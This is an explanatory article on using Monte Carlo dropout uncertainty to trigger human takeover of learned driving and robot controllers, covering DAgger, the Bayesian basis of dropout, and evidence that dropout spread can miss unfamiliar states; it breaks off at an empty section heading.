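# Monte Carlo dropout as a trigger for human intervention in learned controllers

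## Why a learned controller might ask for help

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network is about its output. The network runs several times on the same input, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off, and the spread of the outputs serves as the estimate. Engineers who train networks to drive cars or move robot arms can use this estimate to trigger human intervention. When it passes a chosen threshold, a person takes control until the difficulty is over.

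The *learner* is the network being trained, which papers also call the novice, the agent or the policy. The *expert* supplies correct actions. The expert is meant to be a person, but in many experiments it is another program. A program doesn't have a human's reaction delay or lose concentration, so results obtained with one may not hold for a person. The *gate* is the rule that decides at each moment whether the learner or the expert is in control. A *handover* passes control to the expert, and a *hand-back* returns it to the learner.

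### How small errors compound

The simplest way to train such a controller is behavioural cloning. An expert performs the task, a computer records each state (a camera image, a speed, a position) and the action the expert took, and the network learns to predict the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to label photographs, except that the network's errors affect its later inputs. A steering error moves the car, so the next camera image comes from a position that the expert may never have occupied. The recordings contain little or nothing about what to do there, so further errors become more likely and the car drifts further off course.

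Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the harm when one error leads to others. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a wrong action in the states the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. If errors did not lead to further errors, they would add only Tε.

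Take a learner that errs on one step in a hundred (ε = 0.01) in a task of 100 steps. With separate errors it would make one mistake per run. The quadratic bound allows 100 mistakes, which is every step, so at this length the guarantee has become empty. An actual worst case falls in between. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output of the learner becomes its next input, and where the expected number of mistakes is

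T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / 4ε + 1/2.

The formula describes a two-valued sequence in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip corrects them. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it gives about 29 mistakes. Over shorter sequences, the number of mistakes grows roughly quadratically, from about 0.5 in 10 steps to 1.9 in 20.

More recordings of the same kind do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-optimal planning program. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the data had no examples of the character standing right against one. The trained controller got stuck in that position, however much data the planner supplied. Similarly, in a racing game, a controller trained on a human expert's nearly identical laps did not learn how to get back to the middle of the track.

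### DAgger and its bound

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts from a learner cloned on the expert's recordings and then repeats four steps:

1. Run: the current learner controls the system, and the computer stores the states that it reaches.
2. Label: the expert gives the correct action for each of those states.
3. Add: the new pairs of state and action join all the earlier data.
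4. Retrain: a new learner trains on the whole collection.

In one variant, the system executes the expert's action with probability β at each step of a run, and β decreases from round to round. Either way, the training data come to cover the states the learner reaches through its own mistakes.

With DAgger, the bound on the extra cost falls from T²ε to uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over from the next step onwards. If the expert can always correct a mistake within a step or so, u is about 1, and the learner in the example above is back to one expected mistake in 100 steps (plus that constant) instead of 29. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. u also measures how much a prompt handover can help, because no gate helps much if the damage is done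 before the expert's first action.

In the linear bound, ε is the error rate on the states that the learners reach during training, rather than on the expert's states, and some network of the chosen kind must be able to keep that rate low. The training procedure must also be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single controller chosen in hindsight. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, stresses that such assumptions do not guarantee performance with a finite amount of data. Ross and colleagues do prove a finite-sample version, but it needs on the order of u²T² rounds, which for 100 steps means thousands, and it too is stated relative to the training loss the method achieves. The racing game took far fewer rounds. The kart never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each, while the cloned controller did not improve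 with more laps.

Theorists still disagree about how much of the gap between the two methods is fundamental. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace part of it to the loss function in the older analysis. If training maximises the log-probability that the learner assigns to the expert's action, behavioural cloning of a deterministic expert also achieves growth linear in T, and DAgger cannot improve on it without further assumptions. They tested this prediction on several tasks, including a simulated walking robot, and performance did not deteriorate as tasks got longer.

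Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that this analysis requires the learner to reproduce the expert's actions in a sense that is feasible when choosing among a few buttons but not when setting a steering angle. They prove that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic learner trained only on recordings can grow exponentially with T, which is worse than quadratic growth, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. More elaborate controllers, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can learners trained on demonstrations that are spread widely enough. If the system is unstable, no method that works from recordings alone can avoid it in the worst case. These are constructed worst cases, and the walking robot shows that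 errors in continuous control do not always grow this way. But for driving and manipulation, the original reason for DAgger still holds, because somebody has to show the learner what to do in the situations its own errors lead to.

### Why people struggle with plain DAgger

DAgger gathers that data by letting a half-trained learner drive. This is harmless in a video game but dangerous on a road, because the learner makes the most mistakes in the early rounds and the method has no rule for stopping it before it crashes.

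The labelling is awkward too. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer well because they feel the effect of what they do. If the learner has full control, the person providing labels turns a steering wheel that has no effect. If control switches back and forth at random, the person's inputs take effect only some of the time, which feels like steering lag. People adapt to this lag, so their labels no longer show how they would normally drive. Pilots who sense that they have only partial control tend to overcorrect. In a simulated driving task, Kelly and colleagues saw DAgger become unstable in the later rounds, and they hypothesise that perceived lag was the cause.

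In control theory, two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable together under some patterns of switching. This applies to every gate, however sophisticated, so an alarm that repeatedly turns on and off could be worse than no alarm.

### Who decides, and when

One improvement is to give the expert control only when needed, and in longer, uninterrupted stretches. A person or an automated system must then decide when the expert is needed.

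In *human-gated* supervision, such as HG-DAgger, a person watches the controller and takes over at will. People are good at this because they can anticipate what will happen. But they have to watch all the time, and Kelly and colleagues rule out HG-DAgger for tasks in which a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add in *ThriftyDAgger* that constant watching becomes impractical when a few people supervise many robots.

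In *robot-gated* supervision, the learner decides when to request help, and the person can do something else until then. Hoque and colleagues measure the remaining burden on the person as the number of handovers multiplied by the sum of the time lost in switching and the number of actions the person takes per intervention. Many short interventions can therefore be a greater burden than a few long ones. But a *false alarm*, a request for help that was not needed, wastes the person's time, and a *missed failure*, one that no request preceded, happens while nobody is watching. Monte Carlo dropout is one possible trigger for these requests.

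During training, an intervention may avert an accident, and it also adds labelled data from a state where the learner was in difficulty. If the expert is already labelling every step, the gate can compare the learner's action with the expert's. After deployment there is usually no expert action to compare with, so the gate has only the learner's own signals to go on. If the learner no longer changes, an intervention can help only by averting an accident.

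### An early system that asked

The idea of a learner that asks for help predates its combination with dropout. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014; first published in 2009) trained a simulated car to weave through slower traffic on a highway. The car could keep to its lane, move left, or move right. It asked for a demonstration when the current state was unusually far from anything in the training data, or when the classifier that chose the action had low confidence. The teacher, one of the authors, could also correct mistakes that the car made without asking for help.

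When the car learned only by requesting demonstrations, with automatically set thresholds, it stopped asking after 504 demonstrations. It still spent 1.9% of the time in a test drive in contact with another vehicle, typically because it had merged too close to another car with full confidence. When it learned only from corrections, it stopped colliding after 547 demonstrations, but had 278 collisions during training. Combining requests and corrections also eliminated collisions by the end of training. This took 703 demonstrations, 156 more than corrections alone, and the car had 188 collisions during training, 90 fewer. Chernova and Veloso attribute the extra demonstrations to false alarms, where the car asked for help in states it would have handled correctly anyway.

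The exact figures should not carry much weight because they come from one teacher and one simulator. A greater limitation is that the simulator paused whenever the car asked for help, so the teacher had as long as she liked to respond. In the trials with corrections alone, the game also ran at 2 frames per second instead of 5. In *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019) doubt that requests on demand suit fast tasks with continuous actions, such as real driving. Chernova and Veloso suggested leaving the confidence check on after training as a low-overhead safety feature, but they had not tested it in that role.

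### The argument for a dropout alarm

Cui and colleagues replaced the classifier's confidence with Monte Carlo dropout in a driving network with continuous steering and throttle outputs. They claim that the learner can anticipate its own mistakes, so the expert takes over before a run of bad states begins and the same amount of human time yields more useful training data. This claim depends on four premises.

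1. **Dropout spread is high where training data are thin.** Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, build their gate on this expectation.
2. **Those states are the ones where the learner fails dangerously.** Kelly and colleagues give two reasons to expect it: the learner has had little practice there, and experts tend to keep away from risky places, so that risky places are thinly covered. Hoque and colleagues reply that some familiar states are dangerous as well, because they leave no room for error. Their example is a robot that moves a fork close to a person's mouth. The confident merges in the highway simulator are a case of the same kind.
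3. **The alarm comes early enough.** A real car does not pause while it waits for an answer.
4. **The person who takes over does better than the learner would have done.** This is less obvious than it sounds if the person was busy with something else a second earlier.

Supporters of the method claim that it reduces accidents and yields better training data per hour of human work. Preventing an accident requires all four premises to hold at the same moment, but the data can improve under weaker conditions. A label from a state with little training data can improve the next learner even if no crash was near and the alarm came late, provided that dropout spread does find such states and the person's action there is a good one.

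## How Monte Carlo dropout produces an uncertainty estimate

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting and only later used to measure uncertainty. A network overfits when its many adjustable weights fit chance patterns in the training data, so that it does badly on new inputs. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton and four colleagues (2012) proposed leaving out a random half of the hidden units for each training example. Because any of the other units may be missing, training favours units that are useful in many combinations over units that work only alongside a few specific others.

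Each pattern of present and absent units is a *mask*, and each mask defines a smaller network. A layer of 64 units, the size that Menda and colleagues used in a controller for a simulated running robot, has 2⁶⁴ possible masks. Dropout therefore trains many networks that share weights, although most of the possible masks never occur. The dropout rate, d, is the probability that a given unit is absent. Hinton used 0.5, and Menda and colleagues used 0.05.

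After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and use all the units. To keep the signals at their usual size, the software either multiplies the weights by 1 − d after training or multiplies the surviving signals by 1/(1 − d) during training. Hinton reports that using the full network in this way performs about as well as averaging over many masks. But it gives only one output per input and doesn't show how much the smaller networks' outputs would have differed.

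### Keeping dropout on

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, recover that information by leaving dropout on when the network is in use. N passes on the same observation, each with a new mask, give N actions a₁, …, a_N. Their mean serves as the action and their variance as the uncertainty estimate:

ā = (1/N) Σ aᵢ

s² = (1/N) Σ aᵢ² − ā²

The method does not change the network, so it works on any network that already has dropout. If the action has several components, such as steering and throttle, each has its own mean and variance.

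Suppose that a learner outputs steering commands between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), and that ten passes on one camera image give

0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.13, 0.07, 0.30, 0.40.

The commands add up to 1.50, so the mean is 0.15. Their squares add up to 0.3328, so the variance is 0.03328 − 0.0225, or about 0.0108, and the standard deviation is about 0.104.

Eight of the commands lie between 0.07 and 0.13, and on their own they would have a standard deviation of only about 0.019. The other two produce most of the spread and pull the mean up to 0.15, a command that none of the ten passes gave. Gal and Ghahramani expect the distribution of outputs to have many peaks and caution that the mean and variance give only a glimpse of it. If most masks lead to staying in the lane and a few lead to turning off, the mean command is a slight swerve.

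The full formula for the variance adds a constant, 1/τ, for noise in the data. This constant is the same for every input, so including it would only shift a gate's threshold, and a controller can leave it out.

### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani use Bayesian statistics to argue that the variation in a network's outputs under dropout is related to what the network has failed to learn. This isn't obvious, because disabling units at random will always make the outputs vary.

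Bayesian methods treat the network's weights as unknown. They start with a prior distribution, which describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and use the data to update it to a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. Nearly all the probable weights lead to the same action where data are plentiful, but equally probable weights can lead to different actions where data are missing. This disagreement is the *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of the uncertainty that comes from too little relevant training data.

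For a network of any size, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, q, from some convenient family, and adjusts q until it is as close as possible to the posterior. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL.) Gal and Ghahramani use a family of random masks. To sample from q, one takes the learned weight matrices and sets randomly chosen columns to zero, which is the same as switching off the corresponding units. Finding the best q then means minimising

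−E_q[log p(data | weights)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term measures how badly the sampled networks fit the data. Dropout training already estimates it by drawing one mask per training example and computing the loss. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squares of the weights, which engineers often add as weight decay. So ordinary dropout training with weight decay already fits q, and the N masks at run time are N samples from an approximate posterior. The model behind that posterior is a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built up in layers.

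The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but many networks have it only near the output. It also guarantees only that training looks for the best member of the family, which may still be a poor match. In any sample from q, the weights leaving a unit either all have their learned values or are all zero. Other researchers dispute that the result should be called Bayesian.

Gal and Ghahramani's experiments give the method some support. On ten standard regression datasets, their dropout networks assigned higher likelihood to held-out data than two purpose-built Bayesian approximations did. But the held-out data came from random splits of the same datasets, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones a gate needs to detect. In a second experiment, closer to that case, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric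 carbon dioxide and had them extrapolate far beyond the data. With dropout off, the network predicted a nonsensical value and gave no sign of uncertainty. Turning dropout on left the mean just as wrong but produced a large standard deviation.

How large depended on the type of unit. The spread kept growing with distance from the data in networks of rectified linear units, which pass on any positive signal at full strength. It stayed bounded in networks of tanh units, whose output can't go beyond −1 or 1. A simple case shows why. If dropout acts only on the inputs to the last layer, and the software enlarges the surviving signals, then with many passes the variance approaches

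s² = d/(1 − d) × Σ (wⱼhⱼ)²,

where hⱼ is the signal from unit j and wⱼ is its weight in the final action. A tanh unit caps hⱼ, so the sum has a ceiling however strange the input is. The formula also contains no direct reference to the training data. An unfamiliar state raises the spread only if it happens to produce larger signals, or signals that reach the output through larger weights.

### Adding noise in the situation itself

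*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation, and more data would not reduce it. Causes include fog on the camera lens and an expert who acts differently on different days. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, point out that unlimited sensing could in principle remove it. A learner trained on thousands of foggy images may have little epistemic uncertainty about fog and still be unable to detect the road.

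The constant 1/τ treats this noise as equal everywhere. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, let it vary by giving the network a second output. For each input, the network predicts both an action μ and a variance σ², and training minimises the *heteroscedastic loss* ("heteroscedastic" means that the noise level varies from input to input):

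(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²,

where y is the expert's action. Kendall and Gal halve both terms, which leaves the best values of μ and σ² unchanged.

The training data doesn't need noise labels, because the network learns the variance from its own errors. Suppose its steering typically differs from the expert's by 0.2 in some kind of state, so that the squared error is 0.04. If the network predicts a variance of 0.01 there, the loss is 4 − 4.61 = −0.61. If it predicts 1, the loss is 0.04 + 0 = 0.04. The loss is lowest, at 1 − 3.22 = −2.22, when the predicted variance equals the squared error. Dividing the squared error by the variance penalizes overconfidence, while the logarithm keeps the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. In practice the network outputs log σ² instead of σ², which avoids division by zero.

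Running this two-output network N times with different masks gives N pairs of μᵢ and σᵢ², and the total variance is

[(1/N) Σ μᵢ² − ((1/N) Σ μᵢ)²] + (1/N) Σ σᵢ².

The bracketed term is the dropout variance from before, and the last term is the average predicted noise variance. If the ten steering commands above were the μᵢ, and each pass predicted a variance of 0.0025, the total variance would be 0.0108 + 0.0025 = 0.0133, giving a standard deviation of about 0.115.

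Kendall and Gal checked whether the two parts behave as their names suggest. They trained networks to estimate distances from single photographs, using a quarter, half or all of the Make3D dataset, and tested them on Make3D and on indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset.

| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
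| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Epistemic variance fell with more training data and rose on unfamiliar scenes, while aleatoric variance barely changed. A gate that relied on aleatoric variance alone would therefore miss novel situations. The table also shows that a score has to be interpreted relative to the network that produced it. The network trained on all the data had a lower epistemic variance on unfamiliar scenes (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar ones (7.73). In DAgger, the learner retrains after every round, so the same score can mean something different in each round.

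The separation is also imperfect. When Kendall and Gal modelled each kind of uncertainty alone, the two ranked pixels similarly, which suggests that each partly compensates for the absence of the other. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that both estimates only approximate the true quantities. Menda and colleagues, whose controller has no second output, recommend a dropout rate that reflects both kinds of uncertainty, so the spread in their method is not meant to be purely epistemic.

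Lee and colleagues built both parts into a controller that steers a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car from camera images, with a program as the expert. When an obstacle that was absent from the training data came into view, the predicted uncertainty rose significantly. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart from images, the uncertainty grew with the size of a foreign object pasted into the picture. It was also extremely sensitive to the object's colour, and they switched to greyscale images.

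### Learning the dropout rate

The dropout rate affects the spread directly. In the last-layer formula, the factor d/(1 − d) is 0.053 for a rate of 0.05 and 1 for a rate of 0.5, so if the weights are the same, the higher rate gives a standard deviation more than four times as large. Training changes the weights, which offsets some of this difference. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different spreads, but the spreads were almost indistinguishable by the end of training.

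Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) argue in *Concrete Dropout* that a network should not rely on shrinking its weights to reduce its epistemic uncertainty. With a fixed dropout rate, it has no other way to do so, and if the weights shrink too far, it no longer fits the data. The rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate. The usual way to choose it is to train networks with several candidate rates and compare them, but five candidates for each of five layers already make 3,125 combinations, and the search would have to be repeated each time the dataset grew.

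Concrete Dropout learns the rate of each layer together with the weights. This requires a reason for the rate not to fall straight to zero, since masks usually make it harder to fit the training data. The KL term in the Bayesian objective supplies one. It contains the entropy of the mask,

H(d) = −d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d),

which is largest at d = 0.5, and training earns a reward for keeping it high. The reward is larger for layers with more units, but its weight relative to the average error shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples. With few examples, the learned rate stays near 0.5, and with many, the need to fit the data pushes it down.

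The other obstacle is that a unit is either on or off, so a tiny change in d usually changes nothing and gradient-based training has no slope to follow. Gal and colleagues replace the switch with a number between 0 (on) and 1 (off):

z = sigmoid((1/t) × [log d − log(1 − d) + log u − log(1 − u)]),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and t is a small constant called the temperature, which their code sets to 0.1. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For d = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z of almost exactly 0, and u = 0.95 gives 0.999. The changeover is at u = 0.9, so the unit is off about one time in ten, as it should be, but z now changes smoothly with d.

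In a test on artificial data with known noise, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the aleatoric estimate approached the true noise level. Concrete Dropout mainly reduces tuning effort. On road-scene images, it was only marginally more accurate than a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 (67.4 against 67.2 on a standard measure of overlap), although its uncertainty estimates were better calibrated.

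In a recent example outside control, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained a network to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Its 25 dropout layers all started at a rate of 0.10, and the learned rates ended between 0.078 and 0.143. In five held-out simulations, the true displacement always stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction. If the predictions followed a perfectly calibrated bell curve, this would be expected about 95% of the time, so the estimates were, if anything, slightly too cautious, though five simulations are too few to be sure.

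A learned dropout rate would suit DAgger, whose dataset grows every round, but Menda and colleagues left that for future work. Lee and colleagues used Concrete Dropout in their rally car, but trained on one fixed batch of demonstrations.

### Ten passes or a hundred

A variance estimated from a few passes is imprecise. If the outputs follow a bell curve, the standard error of the variance estimated from N passes is √(2/(N − 1)) times the true variance, which is 47% for ten passes and 14% for a hundred. The ten steering commands have a longer tail than a bell curve, so the errors are larger. In the table, those ten values are the true distribution, and each pass draws one of them at random.

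| | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean command | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Standard error of the variance, relative to its true value | 56% | 17% |
| Chance that no pass gives 0.30 or 0.40 | 11% | 2 in 10 billion |

The last row matters most to a gate. Two of the ten values are large, so the chance of drawing neither in ten passes is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The standard deviation is then about 0.02 instead of 0.10, and the state looks safe. If four of the ten passes give large commands, which is about as likely as drawing none, the standard deviation is around 0.13. When a controller draws new masks several times a second, its score will vary in this way even if nothing on the road changes, and an alarm based on it may switch on and off repeatedly. Dividing by N rather than N − 1 also makes the variance estimate too low on average, by 10% for ten passes and 1% for a hundred.

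Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots and considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Ten may be enough to draw a shaded band on a graph, but a gate compares the score with a sharp threshold, so sampling noise can change its decision. Kendall and Gal used 50 passes, as did Chavare. More passes take more computing time and reduce only the sampling noise. Even a million passes would measure only the variance in the outputs across random masks, which may or may not match the learner's actual uncertainty.

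### Controllers that output a whole trajectory

Some controllers predict a sequence of future actions instead of a single one. Each pass with a new mask gives a trajectory, and the N trajectories give a variance for each action component at each time step. A gate needs a single number, so the designer has to choose how to combine these variances.

Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues (2026), in *VR-DAgger*, do this for a simulated robot hand with ten joints. Their controller predicts 16 steps at a time, and they run it 10 times with dropout on. The score for a given moment is the variance of each action component across the 10 runs, averaged over all the components. They first rescale the components to a common range, because averaging a finger angle with a position in space wouldn't make sense. Averaging can hide disagreement about a single component. If the runs disagree about only one of 20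 components, the average is a twentieth of that component's variance.

Their controller is also a *diffusion policy*, which complicates the estimate. Such a policy starts from random noise and turns it into a trajectory in many small steps, with a network predicting at each step how much noise remains. It therefore gives different trajectories for the same input even with dropout off. This is deliberate, because it lets the policy reproduce several good ways of doing a task instead of averaging them. With dropout on and fresh noise in every pass, the variance has two sources:

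total variance = (average over masks of the variance due to diffusion noise) + (variance between masks of the average action).

Only the second part measures how much the masks disagree. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, and the policy steers −0.3 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The total variance is 0.09, more than eight times that of the ten steering commands, even if every mask gives the same two options with the same probabilities. A gate based on total variance would raise a false alarm in a familiar situation with two good solutions.

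One remedy is to reuse the same diffusion noise in all N passes, including any noise that the policy adds along the way, so that only the masks differ. The result then depends on that one draw of noise, and if the draw lies near the border between the two options, a small effect of the mask can flip the trajectory from one side to the other. Another remedy is to generate several trajectories per mask, average them, and take the variance of the averages. With 10 masks and 10 trajectories each, this takes 100 trajectories, and in the obstacle example diffusion noise would still add about 0.009 to this variance unless the software subtracts it. A sample from the approximate posterior would also need the same mask throughout a trajectory, but the network runs many times within one trajectory, and standard dropout layers draw a new mask at every run.

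Zurbrügg and colleagues do not specify whether they held the diffusion noise fixed, so their score may mix that noise with the variation from dropout. They use the score only to choose moments from recorded failures for a person to review. Diffusion noise adds the most variance where the policy has several options, so the highest scores could fall on those moments instead of the ones where the learner lacks data. A constant amount of extra variance would not change which moments score highest, although it would matter for a live gate with a fixed threshold.

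## When dropout spread misleads

A gate based on dropout needs the spread to be high in states that the training data barely cover. The Bayesian argument suggests it will be, but that argument relies on an approximation. In small networks, where researchers can compare the approximation with a nearly exact answer, the spread often fails to rise where it should.

### A single linear unit

The smallest case is a learner with no hidden layers, whose action is a weighted sum of its inputs, Σ wᵢxᵢ. Dropout on the inputs multiplies each xᵢ by zᵢ/(1 − d), where zᵢ is 0 with probability d and 1 otherwise. This factor averages 1, so the mean action is still Σ wᵢxᵢ. The variance of zᵢ is d(1 − d), so the variance of the factor is d(1 − d)/(1 − d)², or d/(1 − d). Each input has its own independent mask, so the variances add up, which gives the last-layer formula again with inputs in place of the units'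 signals:

s² = d/(1 − d) × Σ (wᵢxᵢ)².

Suppose the two inputs are a car's distance from the middle of the lane and its heading error, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and d is 0.1. For inputs of 0.2 and 0.5, both products are 0.1, the variance is 0.0022 and the standard deviation is 0.047. Doubling both inputs doubles the standard deviation, and setting both to zero makes it zero. The training data affect these numbers only through the two weights. If every recording came from a car well to one side of the lane, the spread would still be lowest in the middle, where the learner has no data.

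The exact Bayesian variance of a linear model grows with the inputs, because an error in a weight matters more when it multiplies a larger input, so a dropout spread that does the same is not necessarily defective. But the exact variance also shrinks with more data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, contains the formulas needed to compare the exact variance with dropout's. A simple example has one input, a true weight of 2, training inputs that are all 1 or −1, noise with a variance of 1 that happens to cancel out, and a standard normal prior on the weight. With n training examples, the exact variance at an input of 1 is 1/(n + 1). Dropout at a rate of 0.1, with the weight decay that the same prior implies, gives a variance of 0.09 × (2n/(n + 1))².

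| Training examples | Exact Bayesian variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.36 |

The dropout variance rises slightly with more data, because weight decay then shrinks the fitted weight less. If the true weight were 0.02 instead of 2, the variance would stay below 0.00004 however few examples there were, and the learner would look certain after nine examples. In this model, dropout variance measures how strongly the action depends on the input, not how well the data determine the weight.

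### More data, same spread

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout spread need not shrink as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a version of this for any network architecture. If the dropout rate and the regulariser (such as weight decay) are fixed, duplicating the whole dataset does not change the trained dropout distribution, because training minimises an average over the examples plus the regulariser, and duplicating every example does not change that average. A learner trained on one recording of each bend in a road therefore has the same spread as one trained on a thousand copies of each recording.

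Osband and colleagues admit that the result is somewhat contrived. New recordings are never exact copies, and they change the fit. Kendall and Gal's distance estimates show that the spread can shrink in practice, but a fixed dropout rate doesn't guarantee that it will. Reducing the weight decay as the dataset grows, as the Bayesian derivation requires, doesn't guarantee it either, since the table above already includes that reduction.

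Learning the dropout rate answers the objection in principle. *Deep Insights* proves that, in the linear case, the best rate goes to zero with unlimited data. Gal and colleagues tested Concrete Dropout on artificial data and found that the epistemic spread fell as the dataset grew. The learned rate for the input layer stayed near zero, leaving almost no dropout of the kind used in the linear example.

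Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout does not guarantee that the dropout rate falls at the right speed. In the linear example with nine training examples and a true weight of 2, the objective in *Deep Insights* is lowest at a dropout rate of about one in ten million, which gives a variance of about 0.0000003 when the exact variance is 0.1. The learned rate therefore removes nearly all of the uncertainty, which the fixed rate overstated threefold. The result is less extreme in larger networks, because their reward for random masks is larger. But Gal reports a network with four hidden layers in which the objective favoured a rate of 0.5 even though training without dropout gave the held-out data a higher likelihood.

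### Gaps in the data

A gate also needs the spread to differ between familiar and unfamiliar states. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a limit on this for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and dropout on those units but not on the inputs. At any point on a straight line between two familiar states, the spread cannot exceed the larger of the spreads at those two states. The network's variance is a constant plus a positively weighted sum of terms (wⱼhⱼ)². As the input moves along the line, each hⱼ is zero up to some point and then rises linearly (or the reverse), so its square is convex. The variance is therefore convex too, and its maximum on any segment of the line is at one of the ends.

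Suppose a driving learner of this kind is trained on recordings at 30 and 90 km/h, and its spread is low at both speeds. If the other inputs stay the same, its spread at 60 km/h must also be low, even if nobody drove at 60. This is true for any weights, so better training can't fix it.

Exact Bayesian inference in the same network does not have this limitation. Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points. They compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and with a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide network. The latter two gave nearly the same results and were much less certain between the clusters than at them, while dropout was equally confident in both places.

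Foong and colleagues prove that a second hidden layer removes the mathematical limit, because some setting of the weights then gives almost any pattern of means and variances. Training did not find such settings, though. Along a line through both clusters, the dropout standard deviation was often about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters, and more layers did not help. In another test, they started from weights that already gave a high spread in the gap, and further training removed it, so the training objective must be at least partly the cause. With dropout on the inputs as well, even a deep network cannot have a low spread in two states that require clearly different actions.

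It is uncertain how far this applies to a learner that steers from camera images. Foong and colleagues say their results matter most for problems with few input variables, where new points often lie between old ones. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) offers some evidence that depth helps. In a gap in the data, a network with three hidden layers was clearly less certain than a network with one, although still more certain than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But those networks used a different approximation, in which each weight has its own normal distribution, so the result is not direct evidence about dropout.

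In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) more recently tested networks with two hidden layers on a curve made of a sine wave and a random quadratic. The networks learned the curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points. No training points lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so predictions there tested interpolation, and predictions beyond the outermost points tested extrapolation. The dropout network had 32 rectified linear units in each hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.15. Djupskås and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled directly.

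The 95% intervals of both comparison methods widened in the gap and beyond the data. The dropout interval had about the same width everywhere, and was sometimes narrower away from the data than near it. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the dropout interval about equally in all regions. Four random starts gave different curves, with mean squared errors from 0.14 to 0.33, but the same flat spread. The result was similar with two inputs. Djupskås and colleagues left a hole in the data and trained a larger dropout network on 10,000 points, against 500 for the Gaussian process, so that both fitted the training region about equally well. Inside the hole, the dropout network made large errors, but its variance did not increase.

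The errors in the hole were real, and the dropout spread did not reflect them, so the evidence against it goes beyond its disagreement with the Gaussian process. That disagreement alone would not prove the dropout spread wrong because, as *Deep Insights* points out, a Gaussian process of this kind assumes from the start that uncertainty grows away from the data.

These are toy problems with one main dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright. Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide networks did become uncertain when extrapolating, but they were extrapolating very far. A convex curve can be almost flat for a long way before it rises, and a learner that has drifted half a metre out of its lane is not very far from its data.

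### Separately trained networks

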